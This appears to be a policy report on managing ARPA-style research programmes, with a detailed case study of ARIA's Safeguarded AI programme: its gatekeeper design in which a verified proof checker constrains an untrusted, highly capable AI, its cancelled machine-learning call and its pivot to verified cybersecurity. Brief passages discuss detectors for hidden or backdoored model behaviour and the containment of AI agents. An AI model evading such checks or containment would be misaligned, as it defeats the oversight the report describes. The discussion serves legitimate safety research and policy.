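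On average, projects gained $0.2m and half a year. Many of these extensions may have been right, but they suggest that directors found it easier to give a struggling team more time than to end its funding. The case for long shots assumes that managers stop most of the failures early and spend the savings on new attempts, but an agency that ends one project in 18 saves much less than this assumes.

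Changes of director seem to have done little harm. About 70% of projects had at least one, and these were no more likely than others to end early or finish on a red rating, and more likely to file a patent application. This is reassuring for agencies whose directors serve fixed terms, although directors assign the ratings, and a new director may quietly drop a predecessor's harder milestones.

A National Academies committee recommended that ARPA-E keep its active style of management. The complaints it recorded were mostly about commercial advice and cost sharing. Firms that already knew how to sell products got little from ARPA-E's business advisers, and the committee warned that milestones for attracting investors could burden a team whose technology was still unproven. Teams usually had to pay 5% to 20% of a project's cost, or half under some agreements, and some people told the committee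 that this kept out small companies and national laboratories. An alignment program should waive this requirement for universities and nonprofits, which have no product to recover the money from.

### Tether's milestones and the universities

The strongest evidence against frequent go/no-go decisions comes from DARPA under Tony Tether, who became director in 2001 and relied heavily on them. Azoulay and colleagues report that the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half during his tenure, while the agency's total funding stayed constant.

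The most detailed figures are for computer science. According to DARPA's own data in the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the agency's spending on the field rose from $546m in fiscal 2001 to $583m in 2004, but the amount that went to universities fell from $214m to $123m, or from 39% to 21% of the total.

Computer scientists complained that DARPA was giving up long-term research. They cited its practice of deciding every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project, an interval the committee's staff called short for fundamental research. An editorial in *Science*, quoted in Computational Complexity (2005), a blog on theoretical computer science, asked where the next generation of breakthroughs in computing would come from and answered, "not in the United States." That forecast was too gloomy, since American companies now build most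 of the leading AI models, but the cuts may still have done damage.

DARPA had other explanations for the decline. Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, written for the association that represents university computing departments, lists the five reasons the agency gave the Senate:

- Its supercomputing program had moved from research to building machines.
- It was funding much less unclassified work on information security.
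- Congress had ended a group of counterterrorism programs that paid universities $11m to $12m a year.
- Its work on intelligent software had moved from research to integration.
- Classified computing research had grown, and universities received none of that money.

None of the five is about milestones. But DARPA's figures explain only about $27m of the $91m decline, or 30%. University funding for information security dropped from $20m to $4m, and the canceled programs account for about another $11m. At the House hearing, Tether gave a different reason, that DARPA now favored multidisciplinary work.

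DARPA's share of research funding at leading computer science departments roughly halved between fiscal 1999 and 2004. Tether arrived two years into that period, so some of the drop may have happened under the previous director.

The milestones and the move away from universities probably had a common cause, a preference for technology that the armed forces could use soon. Tether also classified more research and gave more work to established companies, and either change would have reduced the universities' share even without go/no-go decisions. Milestones may have reduced it further, because a doctoral student needs about five years of funding, and a professor who might lose the money after 12 months has good reason to apply elsewhere. DARPA's figures don't show whether they did, since they sort the money by year and recipient, not by how each program was managed.

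There is better evidence that the reviews slowed the agency down. *Darpa Takes $300 Million Hit* (2007) reported that the Pentagon had cut DARPA's next budget by $300m, about 10%, because the agency wasn't spending its money. An internal Pentagon document said that the regular project reviews had linked money to results more effectively but had also slowed spending. DARPA's budget had grown faster than its number of program managers, so each manager had more money to review. Tether also insisted on approving very small matters, including the names of some research efforts, which probably added to the delay.

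### Theory on a quarterly timetable

Frequent milestones suit some research better than others. The National Academies cite the economist Gustavo Manso, who distinguishes exploiting a known approach from exploring for a new one. Short-term rewards and strict termination rules work well for exploitation, but exploration needs tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon because much of the early work leads nowhere.

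Suppose a mathematician is trying to prove that a certain kind of AI agent will never resist correction, and has a one-in-three chance of finding the proof each year, however long the search has lasted. The chance of success over three years is 70% (1 − (2/3)³), but only 33% if the manager ends the project after one year without a proof. The manager learns nothing about the project's prospects from the missed milestone, because the chance of success in the second year is still one in three. The manager could fund another mathematician with the same yearly chance, but the newcomer would first have to learn the problem.

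Stopping a project over a missed milestone is useful only when the miss makes later success less likely. If a team building a detector for tampered models catches 20% of them after a year while its rivals catch 60%, the manager has reason to expect less from the team's second year.

Real theorists fall between these cases. A year of failed attempts may have ruled out the obvious approaches and made the next year more promising, or it may have shown that the problem is much harder than it looked. A program manager without the right training can't tell which, and quarterly ratings won't help. It would be better to give theorists two or three years of secure funding and ask a few mathematicians once a year whether the failures were informative.

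This applies to a large part of alignment research, including the theory of agency and the mathematical side of debate. Milestones can work for experimental research on debate, interpretability and hidden behavior if the early ones require information and not only scores. "Find out whether the method works on a model ten times larger" is a good second-quarter milestone because either answer helps the manager decide what to do next.

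### ARIA's first annual reviews

ARIA set itself the goal of establishing processes and benchmarks for active management in 2025–26, its third full year. Its active research agreements were already worth £295m at the start of that year and rose to £514m by the end.

ARIA reports that it introduced an annual evaluation of every program to help decide where to invest next. It also began comparing projects against benchmarks to spot and correct slow progress. Teams report every quarter, and ARIA answered 96% of the reports within 30 working days. That is six weeks, almost half of the next quarter, which is too long for a team that has reported a serious problem to wait.

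ARIA's own assessment of its management is mixed. Its internal auditors gave the controls for monitoring programs the highest of four ratings and asked for one minor improvement. In the same year, ARIA added "portfolio management too passive" to its three main strategic risks. These judgments are compatible because auditors check whether procedures exist and staff follow them, and an agency can do both without ever stopping a weak project.

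ARIA has changed some of its programs. It doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, its program on cheaper computing for AI, by adding £50m for a laboratory where start-ups can test new hardware. It also redirected parts of Safeguarded AI and canceled planned funding calls in that program.

ARIA's account of its spending is harder to judge. It left £31.7m, or 17%, of its £183.9m limit unspent, and attributes this to its policy of moving money as evidence comes in. In January 2026 it forecast spending of about £150m, give or take £15m, so its managers expected a total close to the final £152.3m.

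The policy is sensible, and spending money merely because the year is ending would be worse. But ARIA's spending grew fivefold in a year, and it could also have underspent because contracts took longer to sign or programs started late. One program in development is on hold while its director is on extended leave, so not every delay is a response to evidence. ARIA's performance report doesn't give the number of projects the agency stopped or how much of the £31.7m came from them. A short annual list of the projects it expanded, cut and ended, with the amounts, would let outsiders check the explanation. The list might also protect ARIA, because a parent department's budget officials can treat unspent money as unneeded, as happened to DARPA in 2007.

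For AI, an annual review is too slow on its own, because time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at METR's estimated rate. A project can meet every milestone and still deserve to end because a new general-purpose model does the same job. ARIA's call for AI Scientist projects, which test whether AI systems can plan and run real experiments, offers one solution: it funded 12 projects for nine months each. Each project then ends unless someone makes the case for continuing it. Making that case is easier for a manager who likes the team than deciding to stop the project.

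### Signs that the management is failing

People outside a program usually can't judge the research, but a board member or auditor can look for these signs in its records:

- Milestones change after the results arrive, and nearly always become easier. The manager should log every change with its date and reason, and somebody outside the program should read the log once a year.

- No project ever stops. ARPA-E's 6% is a low figure for an agency that takes risks, and a program made up of long shots should end more. A quota would be a mistake, though, because managers would start ending projects to meet it.

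- Almost every rating is green. Only 9% of ARPA-E's projects were green from beginning to end, so a program in which most teams never miss anything has probably set its milestones too low.

- The manager has too many projects to know any of them. ARPA-E's directors could support roughly 20 projects each. If a quarterly review takes a day, including preparation, 20 projects need 80 days a year before the director has visited anybody. Contractors with technical expertise can share the work, but they shouldn't be the only people who understand a project. An easy check is to ask the manager, without notes, what each team learned in the last quarter.

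- The agency can't explain why its failed projects failed. Former ARPA managers told The Learning Agency, an education research organization, that they didn't mind new mistakes but regarded repeated ones as a real failure. Steven Buchsbaum, who had managed programs at DARPA, said that researchers have little incentive to publish data showing conclusively why a project didn't work, so other funders pay to try the same thing again.

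The last sign is especially important in AI safety. If a team finds that its detector misses triggers that work only some of the time, and the program closes without publishing this, a company may later rely on a similar detector before releasing a model. The manager should withhold the final payment until the team delivers a report on what failed, including the test results and the conditions under which it failed. If the details would help an attacker, the report can go to government testers and the labs instead of the public.

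## Safeguarded AI: one programme followed from thesis to redirection

ARIA's Safeguarded AI has been through most of the steps described so far, including canceling work that its director had planned. Its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and had spent years on the idea that mathematics could make AI trustworthy. His program thesis came out in early 2024, and ARIA backed it with £59m. ARIA named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, as scientific director. The program's goal has changed since it started, and it is due to end in late 2027.

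### A gatekeeper for AI that nobody has to trust

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from the limits of testing. Testers put a finite list of questions to a model and estimate how often it misbehaves. They learn a lot if they find a problem, but if they find none, they still know little about the questions they didn't ask. Users can also combine a model's answers in ways no tester tried. Dalrymple wanted something closer to an engineering certificate, with a proven upper limit on the chance of harm that holds for every starting condition within a stated range.

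Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and they include proposals by Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Such a guarantee has three components. The world model mathematically describes the AI's surroundings and how they respond to its actions. The safety specification states which outcomes to prevent and how unlikely they must be. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the modeled world.

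People have verified software for decades, but describing part of the physical world this precisely takes an enormous amount of work. Dalrymple planned to use AI for most of it:

1. Versions of a frontier model work with human scientists to write the world model and the specification piece by piece. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. A training process produces a candidate AI system for the job, in a form that is as easy as possible to verify.
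3. Another version of the frontier model searches for a proof that the candidate meets the specification.
4. A small proof checker, which people have verified separately, accepts or rejects the proof. Only a system with an accepted proof goes into use. After a rejection, the checker's counterexample can go back into training.

Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. The AI that searches for proofs doesn't have to be honest, because the checker rejects false proofs, so Dalrymple was willing to let that AI be far more capable than any person. He limited the AI that helps write the world model and specification to roughly human level, presumably because people have to understand what it writes.

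### Balancing a power grid with a proven controller

A grid operator has to match supply with demand at every moment, or the frequency of the current drifts and equipment disconnects automatically. Batteries and renewable power make this harder. Real-time power dispatch is one of the applications on Dalrymple's list. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The world model would describe every large generator, battery and power line, how fast each can change its output, and how the frequency responds. Some uncertainties have known probabilities, such as how often a power station breaks down. For others, such as how many people will charge their cars on an unusually cold evening, the modelers give only a range, and the proof has to hold across the whole range.

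The specification might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz over the next year be below 1 in 10,000. Testing alone could hardly establish this. The operator would need about 30,000 simulated years without a failure to be 95% confident, and that confidence would apply only to the conditions in the simulation.

Suppose instead that the AI finds a formula that gives every possible state of the grid a risk score of zero or more, with these properties:

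- The score is at least 1 in any state where the frequency is outside the band.
- The score is at most 0.0001 at the start.
- From any state, and for anything the world model allows, the average score one step later is no higher than the score now.

The chance of ever leaving the band is then at most 0.0001. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and cannot borrow. The gambler's average wealth stays at £1, so the chance of ever holding £10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000. Mathematicians call such a formula a barrier certificate. Finding one may be very hard, but the checker only has to confirm the three properties, without simulating the future.

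Dalrymple also described a way to protect the system while it runs. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that a simple backup controller could very likely still return the grid to a safe state. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup controller takes over. This is safe within the model because the verifier confirmed at the previous step that the backup could recover. Other software compares incoming measurements with the world model and warns the operators if the grid does something the model rules out.

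Safety alone would not persuade an operator to switch, so Dalrymple wanted AI to beat existing methods on both performance and robustness in a demonstration in at least one field by the end of the programme. Full use in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds.

### The plan behind the demonstrations

Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers until society had good defenses against dangerous AI. He modeled their choice as a game. Whether the players keep the agreement depends on how long it must last and how much of AI's economic value they can get in the meantime.

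In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple assumed that people currently expect this route to take 30 years of research and to deliver 3% of the value of unrestricted AI. Under those assumptions, nobody would want an agreement. If the research took between 14 and 25 years, everyone would gain from an agreement, but each player would gain more by breaking it. A successful program would persuade people that the figures were 13 years and 6%, and each player would then do best by cooperating as long as the others did. Dalrymple thought the true figures might be better still, at 10 years and 20%.

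These figures are assumptions, and a shift from 13 years to 15 would change the conclusion. But they explain why an AI safety program would work on power grids and supply chains. The demonstrations would give governments evidence that they could restrict AI in this way without giving up too much.

### Three areas and £59m

Dalrymple built the program's three technical areas around objections he expected. Technical area 1 (TA1), Scaffolding, would address the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. TA2, Machine Learning, would address the objection that an AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically. TA3, Applications, would address the objection that nobody would use such a system even if it worked.

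| Area in the 2024 plan | Work | Teams | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Theory: languages for world models, specifications and proofs | 22 | At least 7 projects had closed by September 2026 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Software platform and the tools people use to work with it | 3 to 6 planned | Continued with a larger scope |
| TA1.4 | Social and legal questions, such as who decides which risks are acceptable | 6 | Continued |
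| TA2 | Machine learning | 1 nonprofit planned | Canceled before any award |
| TA3 | Applications | 9 in the first phase | Second phase dropped, and the area turned to cybersecurity |

The largest sum was £18m for machine learning. ARIA (2025) offered another £1m to help up to five teams prepare their bids. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2m for the platform and its tools, with a go/no-go decision after 12 months. That left £25.8m for everything else.

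ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, shows how widely Dalrymple recruited for the theory. The teams came from universities including Edinburgh, Oxford, York, Pisa and Tallinn, and two of the leaders were independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda has no obvious final test of success, led another project. The teams were to write together a single dissertation-length document defining the languages. Dalrymple planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work, and expected some to change problems every quarter or even every month. This criterion suits theorists better than a numerical milestone, although a mathematician with a difficult but unfashionable idea could score badly.

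The machine learning area had the strictest conditions. A method for training AI to meet any specification would also work for a harmful one, so Dalrymple wanted this research kept secret. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for a British nonprofit with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to humanity. Companies and universities could set up such a nonprofit but couldn't host the work themselves. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

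Before the tools existed, the nine application teams received small awards to study what users needed. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker led one of two Oxford projects, which concerned AI that helps run business processes. They planned to check such systems against safety benchmarks using an existing verification tool, according to the University of Oxford (2025). Dalrymple had originally scheduled these awards last but moved them forward after public feedback on the first version of the thesis. Without that change, the theorists might have spent two years developing a language for problems that users did not have.

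### Can anybody model the world well enough?

A proof about a power grid is a proof about a model of the grid. The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the model is right, plus the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Suppose the proof limits the first to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the engineers left out something serious, such as a fault that shuts down every solar inverter from one manufacturer. The total is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it, because almost all of it comes from possible errors in the model.

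Dalrymple acknowledged that researchers commonly regard quantitative guarantees as impossible or impractical. Part of his answer was to choose fields that scientists already understand, where the difficulty is the number of interacting parts and small errors don't quickly grow into large ones. A power grid fits these criteria well, but some of his other examples, such as epidemics and the planning of research, fit badly because they depend on how people react.

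He also wanted the modeling language to express ignorance. If nobody knows the probability of an event, the model should use a range instead of an invented number, and the proof should hold for every value in that range. The guarantee then doesn't depend on made-up probabilities, but wider ranges make it harder to prove anything useful. A controller that has to be safe for every conceivable pattern of demand may have to keep so many power stations on standby that nobody would want to use it.

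Monitoring during operation is a stronger reply. If the monitoring software detects nine in ten departures from the model soon enough for the backup to work, the 1% falls to 0.1%. But the proof that the backup controller can recover depends on the same world model, which has just turned out to be wrong. Using the operators' existing control system as the backup would be safer, because it has a long record in the real world.

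The size of modern AI systems raises another doubt, because the state of a large grid run by a neural network may be too complicated for anyone to find a barrier certificate by hand. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, concedes in *Safeguarded AI* that an exact proof may be out of reach for such systems. The program is pursuing neural certificates instead. Researchers train a second neural network to act as the risk score, and the checker then confirms that this network has the required properties. For a large system, even that check may take a lot of computation.

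Dalrymple loosened the standard in the revised thesis, which also accepts estimates that become correct only as the computation grows without limit, as long as the training includes deliberate attempts to find errors. This makes the research more practical, but any particular estimate could be wrong, so an operator who receives one has something weaker than a proof.

### Who checks the specification?

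The thesis contains a sample specification:

P(somebody is harmed with the AI in control, and would not have been if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The formula makes the AI responsible only for harm that it causes, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. This fails for a grid that the AI balances alone. If the AI did nothing, supply and demand would drift apart and the country would lose power, so an AI that blacked out the whole country could still meet the specification. The problem is easy to fix once somebody notices it, by comparing the AI with the existing control system instead. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an illustration, but a checker would accept a proof based on it.

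Dalrymple proposed to address this kind of problem by having experts audit the models and specifications, other people attack them, and groups representing those affected discuss which risks to accept. The platform would keep a history of every change, as software projects do. Engineers already check safety requirements for aircraft in a similar way and catch many errors.

The harder problem is that AI systems can now write specifications much faster than people can read them. Reviewers therefore have to supervise a system that outperforms them, a problem the gatekeeper had seemed to avoid. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. Part of the platform money pays for tools to help them, for example by showing a reviewer the strangest behavior that a specification would still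 permit. For a power grid, such a tool might have shown reviewers the national blackout.

Guaranteed safe AI therefore still relies on human judgment, but it reduces the amount that people have to judge. It may be better to audit a thousand pages of specification than a neural network with a trillion weights. The program was going to test whether this holds for physical systems, but it changed direction first.

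### Stopping the £18m call

The machine learning call opened on June 25, 2025, with a deadline of October 1. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, he recalls that the technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible. Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, agreed to it during a call. Dalrymple doesn't give the date of the call, but it was probably around the end of September.

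His reason was the speed of AI progress. For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and METR's time horizons showed the same thing. He now thought general-purpose models would soon gain many of the abilities that the new nonprofit would have spent £18m developing.

The evidence available at the time supports him on proofs. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA later cited, researchers gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it didn't measure the harder skill of writing them.

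The nonprofit also had jobs that progress in general models would not obviously take care of, such as training controllers to be easy to verify. AI companies have good reasons to make models better at proofs, which are useful in mathematics and programming, but little reason to make a grid controller verifiable. The cancellation may have left this work without a funder, although Ammann's later plans cover some of it.

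Stopping also hurt the applicants, some of whom had spent months, funded by ARIA, preparing proposals that could run to 50 pages. Waiting until mid-November for a rejection would have been worse for them. ARIA had not signed a contract, so it could redirect the whole £18m. Managers who follow the usual process to the end often feel obliged to fund the best of the proposals they receive.

The decision also removed an organization that other parts of the program depended on. ARIA's timetable had the nonprofit approving the software platform's requirements in May 2026 and taking over maintenance of the platform's code in late summer 2027. The nonprofit was also meant to be the platform's main user, a role now intended for AI agents. Nobody has clearly replaced it as maintainer, and Ammann lists maintenance of the tools among the program's unsolved questions.

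### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of the applications area, in which two to four of the nine teams would have built working products by the end of 2027. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's main page, gives the reason. The original plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have become the normal way to get useful work out of it. But companies released very capable models to the public, and ARIA concluded that the assumption had proved false.

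This explains why the international agreement became less likely. It doesn't explain as clearly why physical applications were dropped, because a grid operator would still want a controller with a proven limit on blackouts. Time was probably a better reason, since Dalrymple said in November that AI might change society sooner than he had thought and that information technology gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. He already had a candidate application in mind, a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

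Ammann succeeded Dalrymple that spring. Dalrymple stayed as technical adviser, so the program kept his knowledge of why it had made its early choices. Ammann had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists.

Her thesis, published in May 2026, changes the program's goal. AI agents write software much faster than people can check it, and the program now aims to close that gap with AI-assisted mathematical modeling and proof. It has dropped the cooperative plan because, Ammann writes, timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now tries to make society more resilient to AI instead. She moved the £18m into tools and renumbered the areas, so TA1 is now Tooling and TA2 is Applications. In documents from 2025, "TA2" refers to the canceled machine learning work.

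The plans for the platform have grown more ambitious. Ammann wants a kind of database in which a program, its specification and its proof are linked objects instead of separate text files. Every claim added to it would need a proof that the checker accepts, and thousands of AI agents could try different proofs at once without blocking each other. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases.

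Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA argues that software has a big advantage over power grids because an attacker who can only send data over a network has to exploit something the code does. If engineers specify what the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, that attacker has nothing to exploit. DARPA's HACMS program had already shown on a small scale that this works.

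ARIA acknowledges that the argument leaves out attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical behavior. It estimates that the kind of attack it hopes to prevent accounts for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so most of that cost would remain even if all software had perfect proofs.

### Build for six weeks, then face the attackers

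The call offered £20m for three to six blue teams, which build and verify software, and one red team, which attacks it. Proposals could be no longer than five pages, a tenth of the limit in the canceled machine learning call. ARIA planned to choose the teams in July and start work on September 1, 2026.

Each cycle lasts eight weeks. A blue team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a stated specification. The red team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to break it and report how. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees with ARIA on its next target. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons grow by about 40% in eight weeks, so a target that was too ambitious in one cycle may be reasonable two cycles later.

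This is a good design for a field that moves so quickly, and it provides a practical way to check the specification. ARIA admits in the call that a specification may be incomplete and that the description of possible attackers may leave out real ones. The red team looks for those gaps, and no organization can be both builder and attacker. ARIA hired the red team on commercial terms and funds the blue teams on research terms, which makes sense because the red team sells a service and the blue teams explore.

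The weak point is that the attacks last only one week, whereas HACMS gave its hackers six weeks with the helicopter. ARIA eventually funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, although its call had set a maximum of six building teams. If most of the eight build software, the red team has less than one working day for each unless its members work in parallel. The red team's earlier access and use of AI should help, but surviving the attacks will be only modest evidence that a component is secure. The program could schedule a longer attack on the best components near the end, after the teams have stopped changing them.

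ARIA describes the projects as ranging from software for containing AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android phones. It expected each team to have two to four people and to use up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. A team that completed all eight cycles by November 2027 could spend £1.6m on computing, roughly half its budget. Another call for building teams opened on September 4, with quarterly decisions, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA reserved the right to choose nobody in a given quarter, an option Dalrymple had discovered only by accident.

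The published sums are hard to reconcile. The original £14.2m for the platform, the £18m that Ammann moved into tooling and the £22m for cybersecurity add up to £54.2m. That would leave £4.8m of the £59m total for the 22 theory teams, six social science and law teams, nine original application teams and the bids for the machine learning award. That seems too little, so either some of the £18m later went to cybersecurity or the total has grown. ARIA could settle this by publishing a one-page breakdown of the £59m.

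It is also unclear who now runs the program. ARIA's program page named Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. By December 2 it no longer listed her or any other director, though it did list Agustín Martínez Suñé as Science + Technology Lead and Dalrymple as adviser. ARIA does not appear to have announced a successor or said whether Ammann has left. A vacancy would matter more here than in a program with annual reviews, because the teams need somebody to approve a new target every eight weeks.

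### What the teams have produced

Most of the results so far are theory and groundwork. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, published a paper in April 2026 on combining proofs about the parts of a system. Engineers often show that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles. Finding one for a whole power grid is very difficult. Capucci and Myers study how to combine the functions of separate parts, where the proof for each part assumes that its neighbors stay within certain limits. Such a method could let engineers verify a grid region by region, but the work is still far from use on a real grid.

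HASH, a start-up working on medicines, has made the most visible progress of the application teams. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, mathematically modelled the main processes, and identified where an AI with safety guarantees would be most useful. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems. In the 2024 plan, this would have been the stage just before a working product.

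The theorists were due to hand over the full definition of their languages in September 2026, so that programmers could finish the platform a year later. At least seven of the 22 projects had closed by that month, including Ohad Kammar's project on the core representation for the whole program. ARIA lists them only as closed, so outsiders can't tell whether they finished as planned or ARIA stopped them.

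By early December the programme page had no results from the first round of attacks on the cybersecurity projects, which was due in October if the teams started on time. It also had no example of an AI controller running a real operation under a proven limit on harm. That is not surprising a year before the programme ends, but the cancellation of the second phase makes it much less likely that the programme will produce one.

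### Fast correction or an easier goal?

ARIA's cancellation of the £18m award is a strong example of active management. Many public funders would have made the award, because the call was open, the criteria were public, and rejecting every applicant would have been awkward to explain. ARIA's staff dropped it after a few conversations, published their reasons within about two months, and had a new thesis out by the following May. They named the assumption that had failed, whereas DARPA let the goal of Strategic Computing fade without explaining what had gone wrong. ARIA's forecast that general-purpose models would become good at formal proof has held up well.

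The change of goal is more debatable. Since 2024, the program has moved from controlling AI that people have no reason to trust to using AI to produce software that people can trust. A verified firewall may protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it doesn't make the AI that wrote it any safer in other work. Ammann's thesis lists as unsolved how far the program can rely on AI that may not be aligned and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, which the gatekeeper was supposed to make less important.

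It is also easier to prove things about software. Its behaviour follows from its code and the chip it runs on, so the world model can be close to exact, and the objection about modelling the world applies much less. The programme thus avoided the hardest part of the original thesis without showing whether it was possible, and moved to a less neglected subject.

Some of the new work could still serve the original purpose. One of the cybersecurity projects is about containing AI agents, which is close to what the gatekeeper was for. Better tools for auditing specifications would help any future attempt at guaranteed safe AI. Ammann also wants to return to physical systems as the methods mature and may open another call in 2027, though a project that starts then would have less than a year to run.

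In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple wanted to keep the machine learning work secret because it could help people misuse AI, and openness brings that risk back. He now hopes that frontier labs will train their next models with the program's open tools, since a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of software tests. That might make AI more reliable and would almost certainly make it more capable. ARIA has published much more about the benefits than about the risk, and it would have been sensible to make the new thesis conditional on an independent estimate of both.

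ARIA was right to stop the machine learning call and had a reasonable case for moving into cybersecurity, but it gave up too much of the work on physical applications. The canceled phase was the only part of the program that would have shown whether a proven limit on harm holds in a real power grid or supply chain. Two teams funded at the same level as the cybersecurity projects would have cost about £5.5m, less than a tenth of the program's budget. Even if both projects had been unsuccessful, the teams could have reported whether the model, the specification or the proof failed first, which anyone who proposes guaranteed safe AI in the future will need to know.

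## Getting results used: transition and the valley of death

When Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, somebody will have to maintain its software and find people to use it. Every ARPA-style program reaches this point. Funders use "transition" to mean passing a result to someone who will use, buy or develop it after the program ends. Many results work in a demonstration but find no user or investor once the research money stops, a gap known as the valley of death.

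### Why working results go unused

Suppose a program produces a detector that finds hidden behavior in AI models. It works on the researchers' machines, but only when the student who wrote it is there to restart it. The program ends in March. A regulator would like to use the detector, but it fixed its budget last autumn and needs a version that its own staff can run. Two engineers could write one in a year for perhaps £400,000, but neither the research funder nor the regulator will pay, because the funder regards the work as product development and the regulator regards it as research. The student leaves to join a lab. A year later, companies store their models in a new format and the detector no longer runs.

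Everyone in this example has acted sensibly. Researchers earn credit for papers, not for maintenance, and users want finished products.

ARPA-style agencies have an additional problem because they choose projects that may not fit any other organization's mission, so there may be nobody to take over the results. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary who founded ARPA, wanted to make sure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission". *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a 2001 Potomac Institute for Policy Studies report, opens with this remark. DARPA funded the study to find out how well its results had reached the military.

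### A parent department that buys technology

DARPA (2024) describes its products as proof-of-concept prototypes that others develop further, so DARPA itself doesn't build the equipment soldiers use. But it belongs to a department that spends huge sums on equipment. Bonvillian and Van Atta's *ARPA-E and DARPA* notes that the armed forces have often provided the first market for DARPA's inventions. A first market matters because early versions are expensive and unreliable.

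DARPA has also used its research budget to create customers for technology it funded. It paid universities to develop better computers for designing chips, and two companies that grew out of Stanford, Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics, sold the results. DARPA then helped its chip researchers buy the machines, and the chips those researchers designed went into later generations of computers.

Having a buyer in the same department doesn't guarantee a handover. In its early years, DARPA kept its missile-defense work until the Pentagon's head of research, John Foster, made the agency transfer it to the Army. Some of DARPA's staff moved with the program, so the Army got both the technology and people who knew why it worked.

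ARPA-E has no buyer like this, because the Department of Energy doesn't buy batteries for cars or turbines for power companies. ARPA-E's users are private firms, and a new component usually has to fit into a system controlled by an established company, which may see the invention as a threat.

Bonvillian and Van Atta, writing when ARPA-E was about two years old, describe how its staff tried to make up for this. One program director invited three experts from the department's fossil energy office to help choose carbon-capture projects, and kept them involved in progress meetings so that the office would be ready to fund the next stage. ARPA-E's staff thought these contacts mattered more than agreements between senior officials. They also approached the military, which has 500 installations and 300,000 buildings that use energy. An AI safety program could do the same by having AISI's testers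 help choose its projects.

### The 2015 audit

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure how often DARPA's results reach users. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO found that DARPA had some success in getting results to users, but GAO couldn't calculate a rate because DARPA defined and recorded these transitions inconsistently.

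DARPA and GAO disagreed, for example, about whether a program to stop algae and barnacles from growing on ships had transitioned. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the program's funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition of transition, so each agency could choose its own. DARPA's 2024 list of possible destinations still includes further development in another part of DARPA, so a result can count as a transition without leaving the agency.

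GAO also studied a random sample of ten programs in detail and linked four factors with success:

- Military or commercial demand for the technology.
- A connection to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest.
- Work with partners who might take over the technology, such as federal buyers.
- Clearly defined technical goals that the program achieved.

GAO considered demand and DARPA's lasting interest the most important factors in transition. Both were generally visible at the start, so a manager can judge a program's prospects before spending much. But the evidence is thin, because GAO studied only ten programs and demand is easier to recognize once somebody has adopted the result.

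The audit found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, leaving the job to program managers and giving them little training in it. DARPA has written that it starts planning for transition before a program launches. Plans may well exist at that stage, but GAO found that the agency's leaders did not regularly check them at reviews.

GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its existing reviews, train managers more, and publish more technical data from finished programs. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program, and that training tailored to each program suited managers who stay only a few years. It rejected the call to publish more data. By 2018 GAO had closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

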